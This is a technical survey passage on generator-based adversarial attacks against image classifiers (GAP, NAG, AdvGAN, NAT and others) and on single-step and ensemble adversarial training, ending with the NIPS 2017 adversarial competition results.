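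Poursaeed and colleagues justify the outer logarithm only by its results, but it may help an untargeted attack by changing how much each image contributes to training. Without it, the gradient with respect to the classifier's logit for the true class is proportional to $1 - p_{\text{true}}$. This factor is 0.01 for an image still labelled correctly with 99% confidence and 0.99 for an image whose true class is already down to 1%, so training would concentrate on the images that need it least. If the outer logarithm is applied to each image separately, it divides the gradient by the cross-entropy, which changes the factor to about 0.99 for the first image and 0.21 for the second. In the targeted loss, the same division favours images that are already close to the target class, which is less clearly an advantage.

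The two untargeted losses performed about equally well. For Inception-v3, the best results came from a third kind of loss, which compares the network's raw scores for different classes instead of its probabilities.

### GAP's results on ImageNet

The table compares GAP's universal perturbations with those of the earlier iterative attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. The figures are fooling rates on the 50,000 validation images, and the budgets are on the 0 to 255 scale.

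| Budget | Network | GAP | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ 10 | VGG-16 | 83.7% | 78.3% |
| L∞ 10 | VGG-19 | 80.1% | 77.8% |
| L∞ 10 | Inception | 82.7% (v3) | 78.9% (v1) |
| L2 2,000 | VGG-16 | 93.9% | 90.3% |
| L2 2,000 | VGG-19 | 94.9% | 84.5% |
| L2 2,000 | ResNet-152 | 79.5% | 88.5% |

The two figures in the Inception row are not directly comparable, because the iterative attack's is for Inception-v1 (also known as GoogLeNet) and GAP's is for the later Inception-v3. In the five fair comparisons, GAP is ahead by 2 to 10 percentage points in four and behind by 9 points on ResNet-152.

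Image-dependent perturbations fooled Inception-v3 on 98.3% of images at L∞ 10 and 99.5% at L∞ 13. On VGG-19, the fooling rate rose from 68.4% at L∞ 7 to 90.7% at L∞ 13. At L∞ 10, giving the generator the image raised the rate by about 16 percentage points on Inception-v3 but only 4 on VGG-19, and on VGG-16 the universal perturbation had the higher rate. Poursaeed and colleagues observed that their image-dependent generator converged to simple patterns that change most predictions, mixed with some features of the input image. If those patterns were nearly universal on the VGG networks, that would explain why the image helped so little there.

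Generating a perturbation for Inception-v3 took an average of 0.28 milliseconds per image on a Titan Xp graphics card. At that rate, perturbing all 1.28 million ImageNet training images would take six minutes. The reported time may be too low, however. In the same paper, a ResNet generator took 336 milliseconds per image on street scenes of 1,024 by 512 pixels, which is 1,200 times as long for images with about six times as many pixels.

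### Four other designs

Researchers proposed several other generators around the same time. *Adversarial Transformation Networks* (Baluja and Fischer, 2017) and *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018), the AdvGAN paper, describe networks trained to alter each image separately. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (Hayes and Danezis, 2017) and *NAG* (Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues, 2017) describe networks trained to turn random numbers into universal perturbations. The designs differ most in what they add to the loss and how strictly they limit the perturbation.

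| Design | Input | Added to the fooling loss | Limit on the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | image or fixed noise | nothing | scaled to at most ε |
| Adversarial Transformation Network | image | distance from the original image | none |
| Universal adversarial network | 100 random numbers | penalty on the norm | scaled to at most ε |
| NAG | 10 random numbers | reward for diversity | every value within ±ε |
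| AdvGAN | image | discriminator, penalty above a set L2 norm | soft |

**Adversarial Transformation Networks.** Baluja and Fischer's work came before GAP. Their generator g outputs an altered image, and its loss for target class t has two parts:

$$\beta\, L_2\big(g(x),\,x\big) + L_2\big(f(g(x)),\ r(f(x),t)\big)$$

Here f(x) is the classifier's list of class probabilities for image x, and L₂ is a loss based on Euclidean distance. The function r raises the target class to 1.5 times the highest probability, then rescales the list so that it adds up to 1. If the clean probabilities are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the target is the third class, r first gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.9) and then (0.33, 0.17, 0.50). The other classes keep their order, which is meant to let the generator succeed with smaller changes to the image.

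The weight β penalises distortion but does not cap it. On MNIST, reducing β from 0.01 to 0.001 raised one generator's success rate from 69.1% to 95.9% and made the digits visibly less faithful to the originals. Poursaeed and colleagues criticise the lack of a fixed bound because it might allow perturbations large enough to notice.

For ImageNet, Baluja and Fischer trained 20 generators against Inception-ResNet-v2, using five designs and four target classes, and tested each on 1,000 validation images. Generators that redrew the whole image caused the network to assign the target label to 56.6% to 92.1% of images. Generators that added a perturbation did so for 43.2% to 85.6% of images when the target was binoculars, soccer ball or zebra, but for at most 0.2% when it was volcano, even though they had chosen their training settings using volcano as the target. These rates can't be compared with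 GAP's at L∞ 10 because Baluja and Fischer don't state a norm for the perturbations.

The generators that added perturbations placed nearly the same pattern in the same place on every image, such as part of a soccer ball in the lower left corner. Baluja and Fischer suggest that a pattern near the edge disturbs the classifier's other leading classes less, which keeps the second part of the loss low.

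**Universal adversarial networks.** Hayes and Danezis posted their paper 12 hours after GAP appeared. They scale the output as GAP does, but begin at a tenth of the permitted size and increase it whenever training stops making progress. With c for the class that the classifier predicts on the clean image, their untargeted loss is:

$$\max\Big\{\log p_c-\max_{i\neq c}\log p_i,\ -\kappa\Big\}+\alpha\,\|\delta\|_p$$

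The first term falls until another class's score exceeds that of c by a margin κ, set to zero. After that, only the second term affects the image, and it reduces the norm. GAP has no such term, so it can use its whole budget even on images for which it has already fooled the classifier.

They report error rates, not fooling rates. At L∞ 10, their perturbations raised the error of three ImageNet networks to between 77.1% and 88.1% on held-out images. On each network, this was slightly higher than the error from their own rerun of the iterative attack. At L2 2,000, the iterative attack was ahead on two of the three networks, although they describe their method as consistently better. Their appendix also compares their error rates with the fooling rates of GAP and NAG as if the two measures were the same. It lists one GAP figure, 79.2%, under Inception-v1, although Poursaeed and colleagues give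 it for Inception-v3.

**NAG** gives its generator ten new random numbers each time, so the same generator can produce as many perturbations as an attacker wants, whereas the universal version of GAP has one fixed input and therefore one output. NAG's last layer applies tanh, which maps each value to between −1 and 1, and multiplies the result by 10. This keeps the perturbation within an L∞ norm of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale. Because tanh acts on each value separately, one extreme value does not shrink the others.

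Random input alone does not ensure variety, because a generator can learn to turn every input into the same pattern. Mopuri and colleagues therefore add a diversity term to their loss. During training, each image in a batch receives two different perturbations, and the loss falls as the classifier's predicted probabilities for the two versions move further apart. The term measures variety by its effect on the classifier, so it does not reward two patterns that look different but lead to the same predictions.

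With perturbations limited to an L∞ norm of 10, NAG's mean fooling rates on seven ImageNet networks ranged from 77.6% for VGG-16 to 96.4% for CaffeNet. Of the six networks with a published comparison, NAG had a higher fooling rate than the iterative attack on five and a slightly lower one on VGG-16. To measure diversity, Mopuri and colleagues counted how many labels account for 95% of the classifier's predictions on perturbed images. For VGG-F, the count was 257 with NAG and 173 with the iterative attack.

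Variety has a cost in fooling rate. The weight λ in this experiment on ResNet-50 multiplies the diversity term:

| λ | Fooling rate | Labels covering 95% of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.0% | 253 |
| 1 | 86.6% | 315 |
| 10 | 76.3% | 348 |

Hayes and Danezis used no diversity term. On CIFAR-10, their generators had error rates within about one point of each other whether they were trained on fresh random inputs or on a single fixed input. Their outputs were less varied, though, and had high structural similarity to one another.

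**AdvGAN.** A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains a generator against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. In GAP and NAG, the fixed classifier takes the discriminator's place. AdvGAN has both. Its discriminator D compares clean images with perturbed ones, and the generator's loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\max\big(0,\ \|g(x)\|_2-c\big)$$

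The first term is low when the classifier outputs the target label, and the second is low when D classifies the perturbed image as an original. The third, called a hinge loss, is zero when the perturbation's L2 norm is at most c and increases as the norm rises above c. Because this loss is averaged over images, the generator can exceed c on some of them if that lowers the other terms enough. *PAR-AdvGAN* (2025), a later variant, also describes this hinge loss as AdvGAN's method of controlling perturbation size. To compare attacks, Xiao and colleagues generated all examples under a hard L∞ limit.

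The evidence on whether a discriminator helps is mixed. On MNIST, with an L∞ limit of 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale, AdvGAN's success rate was 98.3% with the full loss and 91.1% without the discriminator term. Poursaeed and colleagues got worse results when they added a discriminator loss to GAP. Their generator already had a hard norm limit, so training it for realism as well may only have restricted it further.

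Xiao and colleagues tested AdvGAN on only 100 ImageNet images, perturbing each toward a random wrong class with an L∞ limit of 0.01, presumably on the 0 to 1 scale (about 2.6 on the 0 to 255 scale). Inception-v3 output the target class every time. Crowd workers who saw each clean and perturbed pair for two seconds picked the perturbed image as more realistic 49.4% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

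All these generators need the classifier's gradients during training. An attacker without access to them can train a copy on the classifier's outputs and then train the generator against the copy. AdvGAN's success rate against one MNIST classifier was only 30.7% when the copy was trained on clean images alone, because the copy did not match the classifier well enough on perturbed ones. The rate rose to 93.4% when Xiao and colleagues alternated between training the generator and retraining the copy on the classifier's outputs for the newest adversarial examples.

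### Training on several classifiers at once

An attacker can train one generator to fool several networks by feeding the same perturbed image to all of them and adding up their losses. GAP weights each loss by how hard the network is to fool. The rates below are for universal perturbations with an L2 norm of 2,000.

| Generator trained on | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 93.9% | 89.6% | 52.2% |
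| VGG-19 | 88.0% | 94.9% | 49.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 31.9% | 30.6% | 79.5% |
| VGG-16 and VGG-19 | 90.5% | 90.1% | 54.1% |

Joint training lowered the generator's performance by 3 to 5 points on the two VGG networks and raised it by 2 points on ResNet-152, which the joint generator had not trained on. Poursaeed and colleagues take the gain as evidence that joint training improves transfer. The gain is small, perhaps because VGG-16 and VGG-19 are so alike that the second network adds little.

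NAG provides a better test because its classifiers are more varied. Mopuri and colleagues trained one generator on VGG-F, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, then used it to attack three networks not used in training. The mean fooling rate was 76.4%, compared with 60.2% to 71.3% for generators trained on one of the four. A generator trained on all seven networks fooled them at a mean rate of 80.1%, but its rate on each network was 4 to 11 points lower than that of a generator trained on that network alone.

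Training one generator against several networks can weaken its attack on some more than others. On CIFAR-10, Hayes and Danezis trained a single generator against VGG-19, ResNet-101 and DenseNet. The error rates it caused on ResNet-101 and DenseNet were within a percentage point of those caused by specialised generators, but on VGG-19 it caused an error rate of 49.9%, compared with 66.6% for the specialised generator. Even generators trained only on ResNet-101 or only on DenseNet did slightly better on VGG-19 than the joint one. Using a plain sum of losses evidently let the two easier networks dominate training.

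### Losses on internal features

The losses described so far depend on the classifier's final output, which varies with the details of each network. Since about 2020, much of the work on generators has aimed to make perturbations transfer to unknown classifiers. Wang and colleagues count generators as one of six families of transfer attack. Many of the newer losses are based on features, the values that the layers inside a classifier compute.

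In *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models*, Hashemi, Bär and colleagues (2021) targeted the first layer. They compared the average feature maps of VGG-16 and ResNet-152 using a structural similarity index, where identical images score 1. The score was 0.57 in the first layer, 0.17 in the second and 0.01 by the fifth. A perturbation that strongly excites the first layer of one network might therefore do the same in another. The researchers kept GAP's scaling and trained the generator with a weight of 0.7 on raising the classification loss and 0.3 on raising the size of the first layer's average response.

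At L∞ 10, this gave fooling rates of 95.7% on VGG-16, 94.0% on VGG-19 and 90.4% on ResNet-152. The first two are 12 and 14 points above GAP's, but the first-layer loss may not account for all of the gain. When Hashemi and colleagues removed it, their generator still fooled VGG-16 on 92.9% of a separate set of images, compared with GAP's 83.7%. The loss mattered far more on VGG-19, where the rate without it was 71.9%. Used alone, it fooled the networks on only 7.0% of images on average, no better than random noise with the same L∞ limit. Their table of rival methods lists GAP at 82.7% on ResNet-152, but that is GAP's result for Inception-v3.

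Perturbations built on ResNet-152 fooled VGG-16 on 86.2% of images, while those built on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-152 on 36.3%, compared with 63.4% for the iterative attack in the same direction. A deep source network is not always better, since VGG-16 was the better network to train on for GAP at L2 2,000.

Other generators use a layer in the middle of the network. They maximise the distance between the features of the clean image and those of the perturbed one:

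$$\ell = -\,\|f_l(x)-f_l(x+\delta)\|_2^2$$

where $f_l(x)$ stands for all the features at layer l. Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, examined a generator trained with this loss, a method called LTP, on layer 18 of VGG-16. The layer has 512 channels, which they call neurons, each of which responds to a certain kind of visual pattern. The generator changed one neuron greatly and a handful of others moderately, and left about 83% of them largely unaffected. The eight neurons that changed most all responded to similar circular textures, and the generator drew such textures on every image.

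The loss makes this outcome likely because it adds up the changes over all neurons. A very large change in one neuron therefore counts as much as moderate changes in many, and a texture that excites that neuron works on almost any image. An unknown classifier that depends less on circular textures should then be harder to fool.

NAT's remedy is to train a separate generator for each neuron j:

$$\ell_j = -\,\|f_l^{\,j}(x)-f_l^{\,j}(x+\delta)\|_2^2$$

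Nakka and Alahi first trained all 512 generators on about 3% of the ImageNet training images, then fully trained the 40 that best fooled another network, DenseNet-121. Each generator produces its own kind of texture, so the variety comes mainly from having many generators. The table gives mean fooling rates on 5,000 validation images with a budget of 10. Hybrid models include networks that combine convolutions with transformer layers.

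| Target networks | GAP | LTP | NAT, 1 generator | NAT, 10 generators | NAT, 40 generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional | 59.2% | 71.5% | 84.0% | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| 7 transformers | 16.0% | 15.5% | 25.0% | 44.9% | 53.5% |
| 18 hybrid or efficient | 27.2% | 35.4% | 53.6% | 74.1% | 79.1% |

The single-generator column is the fair comparison with GAP and LTP, and NAT has a higher fooling rate than both in all three groups. In the last two columns, an image counts as fooled if any one of the 10 or 40 perturbations changes its label. Repeated attempts raise the fooling rate of any attack whose outputs vary, and Nakka and Alahi did not give the other methods as many. Even with repeated attempts, the rates are low for transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, unlike the convolutional VGG-16 used to train all the generators.

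*Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) uses features from a vision transformer trained without labels. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, also report strong transfer to transformers, but without training a generator. They use the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, an image-generation system. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. For each image, they adjust the code over 150 steps so that the reconstruction fools a surrogate classifier.

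With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, their attack had a success rate of 71.3% on the transformer ViT-B/16, compared with 49.5% for the best competing attack. It enforces its L∞ limit of 16 only by penalizing the average excess, so some pixels may exceed the limit. The attack is also slow because each step tests four randomly resized and cropped versions of the image, for a total of 600 passes through the classifier per image.

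### Why speed and diversity matter for training

In adversarial training, a ten-step PGD attack on every ImageNet training image takes about 12.8 million forward and backward passes through the classifier. A trained generator can perturb the same images with one forward pass per image, or 1.28 million in total. Xiao and colleagues timed AdvGAN at under 0.01 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for an attack that optimises each example separately.

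These times exclude training the generator, which can require a lot of compute. In NAT's first round, training 512 generators for 15 minutes each adds up to 128 hours, and the best 40 are then trained fully. Baluja and Fischer expect a generator to be faster than a single-step gradient attack only if it is not much larger than the classifier.

During adversarial training, the generator also has to be updated, because the classifier keeps changing and a generator fitted to an earlier version may stop working. Updating it once per batch takes one forward and backward pass through the classifier, about the same as a single-step attack, plus the generator's own computation. This is much less computation than PGD needs, but no less than FGSM needs.

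A classifier trained on one fixed pattern can lower its loss by learning to ignore it, and may remain vulnerable to others. Mopuri and colleagues note that repeated runs of the iterative universal attack give very similar patterns and that each new pattern requires another full run, whereas NAG generates a new pattern for each random input in one pass. They argue that a large and varied supply would expose a classifier to more of the perturbations that can fool it during training. Their count of the labels that the perturbations produce only partly supports this argument, since a set of perturbations can produce many different labels and still leave out whole groups of effective patterns.

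Baluja and Fischer proposed an adversarial training procedure that uses both properties. It trains several generators against a saved version of the classifier, each with a different target class, and replaces part of every training batch with their outputs. An altered image enters the batch only if it fools the current classifier and stays close enough to the original. When a generator stops producing such images, a new one with another target class replaces it. Training a generator against Inception-ResNet-v2 took hours, while training the classifier itself took weeks, so they considered it practical to train replacements, but they left testing the procedure to future work.

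## Training on single-step adversarial examples

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier against a single-step gradient attack, before anyone had trained one against a generator. The network was almost as accurate on images perturbed by that attack as on clean ones, but it lost most of this robustness under other attacks, including some that the researchers ran themselves.

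### The 2016 recipe

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception-v3 on 50 machines, each working through minibatches of 32 images. For 16 of the 32, the machine computed a perturbation with the network's current weights, using the single-step least-likely-class attack. The perturbed versions replaced the originals, and the network took one training step on the mixture. With m for the size of the minibatch and k for the number of perturbed images in it, the loss was:

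$$\text{Loss}=\frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\left(\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{clean}}L(X_i,y_i)+\lambda\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{perturbed}}L(X_i^{adv},y_i)\right)$$

The weight λ was 0.3, so the denominator is 16 + 0.3 × 16 = 20.8. The perturbed images contribute 4.8 of this, or about 23% of the total weight, although they make up half the minibatch.

Kurakin and colleagues chose half after trying other proportions. The accuracies under attack in this table are for the single-step least-likely-class attack with an L∞ budget of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. All budgets in this section use that scale unless another is given.

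| Perturbed images out of 32 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.2% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 78.3% | 65.8% |
| 8 | 78.1% | 70.5% |
| 16 | 77.6% | 75.4% |
| 24 | 77.1% | 76.0% |
| 32 | 76.3% | 75.8% |

Using more than 16 perturbed images per minibatch lowered clean accuracy by up to 1.3 points and barely improved accuracy under attack. Even four, with about 4% of the loss weight at λ = 0.3, more than doubled accuracy under attack without lowering clean accuracy.

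Mixing clean and perturbed images in each minibatch mattered because of batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network by their mean and variance over the current minibatch. At test time, the network uses fixed averages of these statistics instead. If some minibatches were all clean and others all perturbed, the network would train under two different sets of statistics, and the averages would probably fit neither.

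Kurakin and colleagues also varied the perturbation budget, ε, because a network trained with a fixed ε became robust only to perturbations of that size. They drew a new ε for each image from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 8, truncated to between 0 and 16. Small budgets were therefore more common than large ones, and the average was about 5.8.

### Robust to one step, not to twenty

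The table gives the share of validation images that the network classified correctly, before and after adversarial training. The multi-step attack changes each pixel value by 1 per step and takes 20 steps when the L∞ limit is 16.

| Attack | Training | Clean | L∞ 2 | L∞ 4 | L∞ 8 | L∞ 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step, least likely class | ordinary | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
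| Single-step, least likely class | adversarial | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Multi-step, least likely class | ordinary | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Multi-step, least likely class | adversarial | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

At L∞ 16, adversarial training raised accuracy under the single-step attack from 29.5% to 73.9% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.8 points. Under the multi-step version of the same attack, the adversarially trained network classified 1.5% of images correctly, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary network. Under the basic iterative method, its accuracy was 23.2%, slightly below the ordinary network's 25.9%.

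In the single-step results, the trained network's accuracy rises from 73.5% at L∞ 2 to 74.5% at L∞ 8. A larger perturbation budget can't make the worst case easier, so the attack must have missed perturbations that would have fooled the network.

Kurakin and colleagues also trained on multi-step examples but saw no benefit, and suggested that much larger networks might be necessary. Later work that used more computation did find a benefit. In Kurakin and colleagues' experiments, widening the adversarially trained network consistently narrowed the gap between its accuracy on clean images and on single-step adversarial examples, and at twice the usual width the gap had almost closed. Even the widest network was still much less accurate on multi-step examples than on clean images.

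They still saw some protection against black-box attackers, because multi-step examples transferred poorly. Among examples at L∞ 16 that fooled the network they were built on, another undefended network misclassified 47% to 59% of those from FGSM but only 9% to 15% of those from the multi-step least-likely-class attack. If an adversarially trained network resisted single-step attacks, and the multi-step attacks that broke it rarely transferred, an attacker without its weights would have few effective attacks. This argument assumes that a network robust to single-step examples built on itself is also robust to those built on other networks, which turned out to be false.

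### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested a network with FGSM instead of the least-likely-class attack, it became more accurate on perturbed images than on clean ones. Its accuracy was 76.6% on clean images, 88.7% on images with FGSM perturbations of L∞ size 8, and 87.0% at size 16.

This happens because FGSM computes the gradient of the loss for the true class, so the pattern of increases and decreases it adds to an image depends on that class. One gradient step is a simple, predictable transformation, and a network that sees enough of these patterns during training can learn to recognise the class from them. Kurakin and colleagues say that an image's label has leaked if the network classifies the perturbed image correctly when the attack used the true label, but incorrectly when it did not.

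Leaking also inflates the fooling rate, because accuracy can rise from 76.6% to 87.0% only if the perturbation changed the prediction from wrong to right on at least 10.4% of the images.

The remedy is an attack that does not use the true label. For testing, Kurakin and colleagues recommend replacing the true label in FGSM with the label that the network predicts. This replacement worked badly for training, where the resulting network had 40.0% accuracy under FGSM at L∞ 16, hardly better than the 36.7% of an ordinary network. Training with attacks that target the least likely class gave 72.2%, and targeting a random class gave 72.5%. Because of these results, the final recipe uses the least likely class. When that attack was used in both training and testing, accuracy on perturbed images stayed below clean accuracy. This was also true of multi-step attacks, presumably because their output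 is more varied.

Kurakin and colleagues found the same label leaking in the MNIST classifier from the original FGSM paper. It affected at most 79 of 10,000 test images, too few to outweigh the errors the attack caused, which explains why nobody had noticed it.

### The degenerate minimum

Generating adversarial examples without the true label prevents label leaking, but the network can still lower its training loss without becoming robust. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) examined two networks in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*: the Inception-v3 from the 2016 work and an Inception-ResNet-v2 that they trained the same way.

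Single-step training replaces the worst perturbation in the min-max problem with whatever one gradient step produces. The training loss can then be low because no perturbation within the budget does much harm, which is the aim. It can also be low because the gradient at each training image points in a useless direction, so that the attack returns a harmless perturbation while harmful ones still exist:

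$$L(\theta,\,x+\delta_{\text{single-step}},\,y)\ \ll\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

Tramèr and colleagues call this solution a degenerate minimum. Training can reach it because adjusting the model's weights also changes the gradient that the attack uses. The result is gradient masking, in which gradients point an attack in the wrong direction even though adversarial examples still exist near the input.

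A simplified case with one pixel value shows how this can happen. Suppose that the loss falls slightly as the value increases by 1, then climbs steeply until the increase reaches 16, but barely changes as the value decreases. The gradient at the original image points toward lower values, so a single-step attack decreases the value by 16 and fails to raise the loss much. If the attacker first increased the value by 8, the gradient there would point toward the higher loss.

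Measurements on 1,000 test images fit this account. On average, the single-step attack produced 19% of the loss that a strong multi-step attack produced on an ordinary Inception-v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained version. The cosine similarity between single-step and multi-step perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The trained network's average gradient was larger than the ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10), which is evidence against a very flat loss as the cause of the weaker attacks.

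Transfer attacks give more direct evidence because they use the gradients of a surrogate model, which the network being tested can't mask. The table shows error rates on 10,000 test images for single-step least-likely-class attacks with an L∞ perturbation size of 16/256 on the 0 to 1 pixel scale, or about 16 on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Attack built on | Error of adversarially trained Inception-v3 | Error of ordinary Inception-v4 |
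|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Inception-v4 | 36.3% | 60.2% (white-box) |
| Ordinary Inception-v3 | 35.6% | 39.2% |
| Adversarially trained Inception-v3 | 26.6% (white-box) | 31.1% |

An attack normally works best on the network it was built on, but perturbations built on Inception-v4 caused more errors in the adversarially trained network than perturbations built with that network's own weights (36.3% against 26.6%). The trained network's error on clean images was 22.0%, so the white-box attack added less than 5 points and the transferred attack about 14. Perturbations built on the trained network were also weak against Inception-v4, which had no adversarial training (last column). Training had therefore made the attack produce weaker perturbations, rather than just teaching the network to resist the kind it saw in training.

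Tramèr and colleagues then built an attack to get around the masking. It takes a random step of size α before computing its one gradient:

$$X'=X+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(z),\qquad X^{adv}=X'-(\epsilon-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{X'}J(X',y_{LL})\big)$$

where z is random normal noise. The two steps together can't exceed ε. With α at half of ε, as in their tests, the steps either add up to a change of ε or cancel out. If the signs of the two steps are unrelated, about half the values end up where they started, so the attack gives up much of its budget.

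Adding a random first step made the attack far stronger against the adversarially trained Inception-v3, raising its error from 26.6% to 64.8%. Using the gradient for both steps caused only 58.3% error, so a random direction was a better first step than the network's own gradient. On the ordinary Inception-v3, where the gradient was more informative, two gradient steps caused more error (86.3%) than the random start (80.0%).

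Adding the random step during training did not solve the problem at first. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier this way, and its accuracy was over 90% under the same attack but 18.0% under 20-step PGD. Single-step training later became more useful. In *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026) credit a method called fast adversarial training with reasonable robustness in much less training time.

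### Perturbations from other networks

Tramèr and colleagues' solution, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the perturbations from one or more fixed networks that have already finished ordinary training. For each minibatch, it picks the source of the perturbations at random from these networks and the network in training. As before, half the images in each minibatch are perturbed and have correct labels. The network in training can still weaken attacks built on itself, but to lower its loss on images perturbed using the fixed networks, it must classify them correctly. Tramèr and colleagues preferred this method to training a generator alongside the classifier, which they expected to need careful tuning to avoid similar degenerate solutions.

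The fixed networks' gradients can be computed once for the whole training set, so each minibatch can require less computation on average than in ordinary single-step adversarial training. But training converges more slowly. The two Inception-v3 networks needed about 280 passes through the training set, compared with 187 for the 2016 recipe.

Tramèr and colleagues trained three networks. Later papers use them so often that their abbreviations have become standard. Inc-v3-ens3 was trained with two fixed networks, Inception-v3 and a ResNet-50, as additional sources of adversarial examples. Inc-v3-ens4 added a third, Inception-ResNet-v2. IncRes-v2-ens, an Inception-ResNet-v2, used Inception-v3 and an ordinarily trained Inception-ResNet-v2. The table shows their top-1 error rates for perturbations of size 16/256 on a 0 to 1 pixel scale. The last column gives the highest error rate from 20 transfer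 attacks built on networks not used in training.

| Network | Clean | White-box, single-step | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception-v3, 2016 recipe | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inc-v3-ens3 | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inc-v3-ens4 | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, 2016 recipe | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
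| IncRes-v2-ens | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Ensemble training lowered the worst transfer error by about 7 points compared with the 2016 recipe on both architectures, but it also lowered clean accuracy by up to 2 points. White-box single-step error rose, partly because the networks were trained on fewer such perturbations. The additional source in Inc-v3-ens4 lowered the worst transfer error by only 0.6 points and raised the white-box error by 13 points. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that variety among the perturbations helps a little, but most of the benefit comes from separating the attack from the network being trained.

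The gradients also became more useful to an attacker, as expected if there is less masking. The single-step attack reached 13% of the multi-step loss on Inc-v3-ens3 and 18% on Inc-v3-ens4, compared with 7% under the 2016 recipe and 19% for an ordinary network. Two gradient steps again worked better than a random step followed by a gradient step.

None of this made the networks robust to white-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues report that multi-step and random-start attacks caused about as many errors as they did on the 2016 network, or nearly 65% for the random-start attack and more than 98% for the full multi-step attack. They present the method as a defence against black-box attackers only, and support that claim with a theorem. It bounds the error under a future attack by the error under the attacks used in training, plus a term that grows with the difference between the future attack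 and the training attacks. The bound is therefore useful only if future attacks resemble those used in training, which no theorem could guarantee.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

A public competition soon tested the method against attacks that its inventors had not chosen. Google Brain organised it for NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules and results. Teams submitted attacks, which perturbed images, or defences, which classified them, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence. The attacks could not query the defences. The final round used 5,000 new photographs labelled with ImageNet classes and an L∞ budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16, chosen at random for each batch of 100 images. A defence's score was its average accuracy over all the attacks.

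IncRes-v2-ens came first of 70 submissions in the first trial round, with a score of 95.3%. Its accuracy on clean images was 97.9%, much higher than on the standard validation set, because the organisers had chosen easy photographs. Tramèr and colleagues then published the network's weights so that other teams could build on it or attack it directly. The organisers used it as a baseline in the final round, which had 107 defences and 156 attacks, and it came 56th.

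| Final rank | Defence | Average accuracy | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Network that removes perturbations before classification | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | Random resizing and padding, then IncRes-v2-ens | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 24 | Random perturbation, then IncRes-v2-ens | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | IncRes-v2-ens alone | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The averages overstate the robustness of all four defences because they include many weak attacks. The baseline's 1.9% is close to the 2016 network's score under a white-box multi-step attack, which is unsurprising because the attackers had the baseline's weights.

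The highest worst-case accuracy of any defence was 53.6%. This defence added random perturbations to the images before passing them to an unchanged IncRes-v2-ens, and it reached that accuracy even against attacks aimed at the published weights. However, the attackers did not know that the defence would alter the images first, and an attack designed for the random step could have done better. Robust accuracy against all 156 attacks together would probably be lower.

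### Later transfer attacks

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), the team that won both attack tracks, had already shown in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* that an attacker could fool ensemble-trained networks without access to their weights. They used the momentum attack against six networks at once by averaging their raw class scores, then tested the resulting images on a seventh. With an L∞ perturbation limit of 16, this fooled Inc-v3-ens3 on 37.6% of images, Inc-v3-ens4 on 40.3% and IncRes-v2-ens on 23.3%. All the networks had classified the clean versions of these images correctly. When the attack used Inception-v3 as its only surrogate, the rates were 15.1%, 15.2% and 7.8%.

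The six surrogates included the other two ensemble-trained networks, which may have helped the attack. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, found on CIFAR-10 that multi-step attacks transfer well between networks with the same kind of training. At L∞ 16, a network trained with the 2016 recipe had 55.8% accuracy on examples from an undefended network and 28.5% on examples from another network trained with that recipe. The earlier finding that multi-step attacks transfer poorly came from tests on undefended networks, so it did not cover attackers with a defended surrogate. Na and colleagues also used their observation for defence, adding multi-step examples from an already defended network to the training data.

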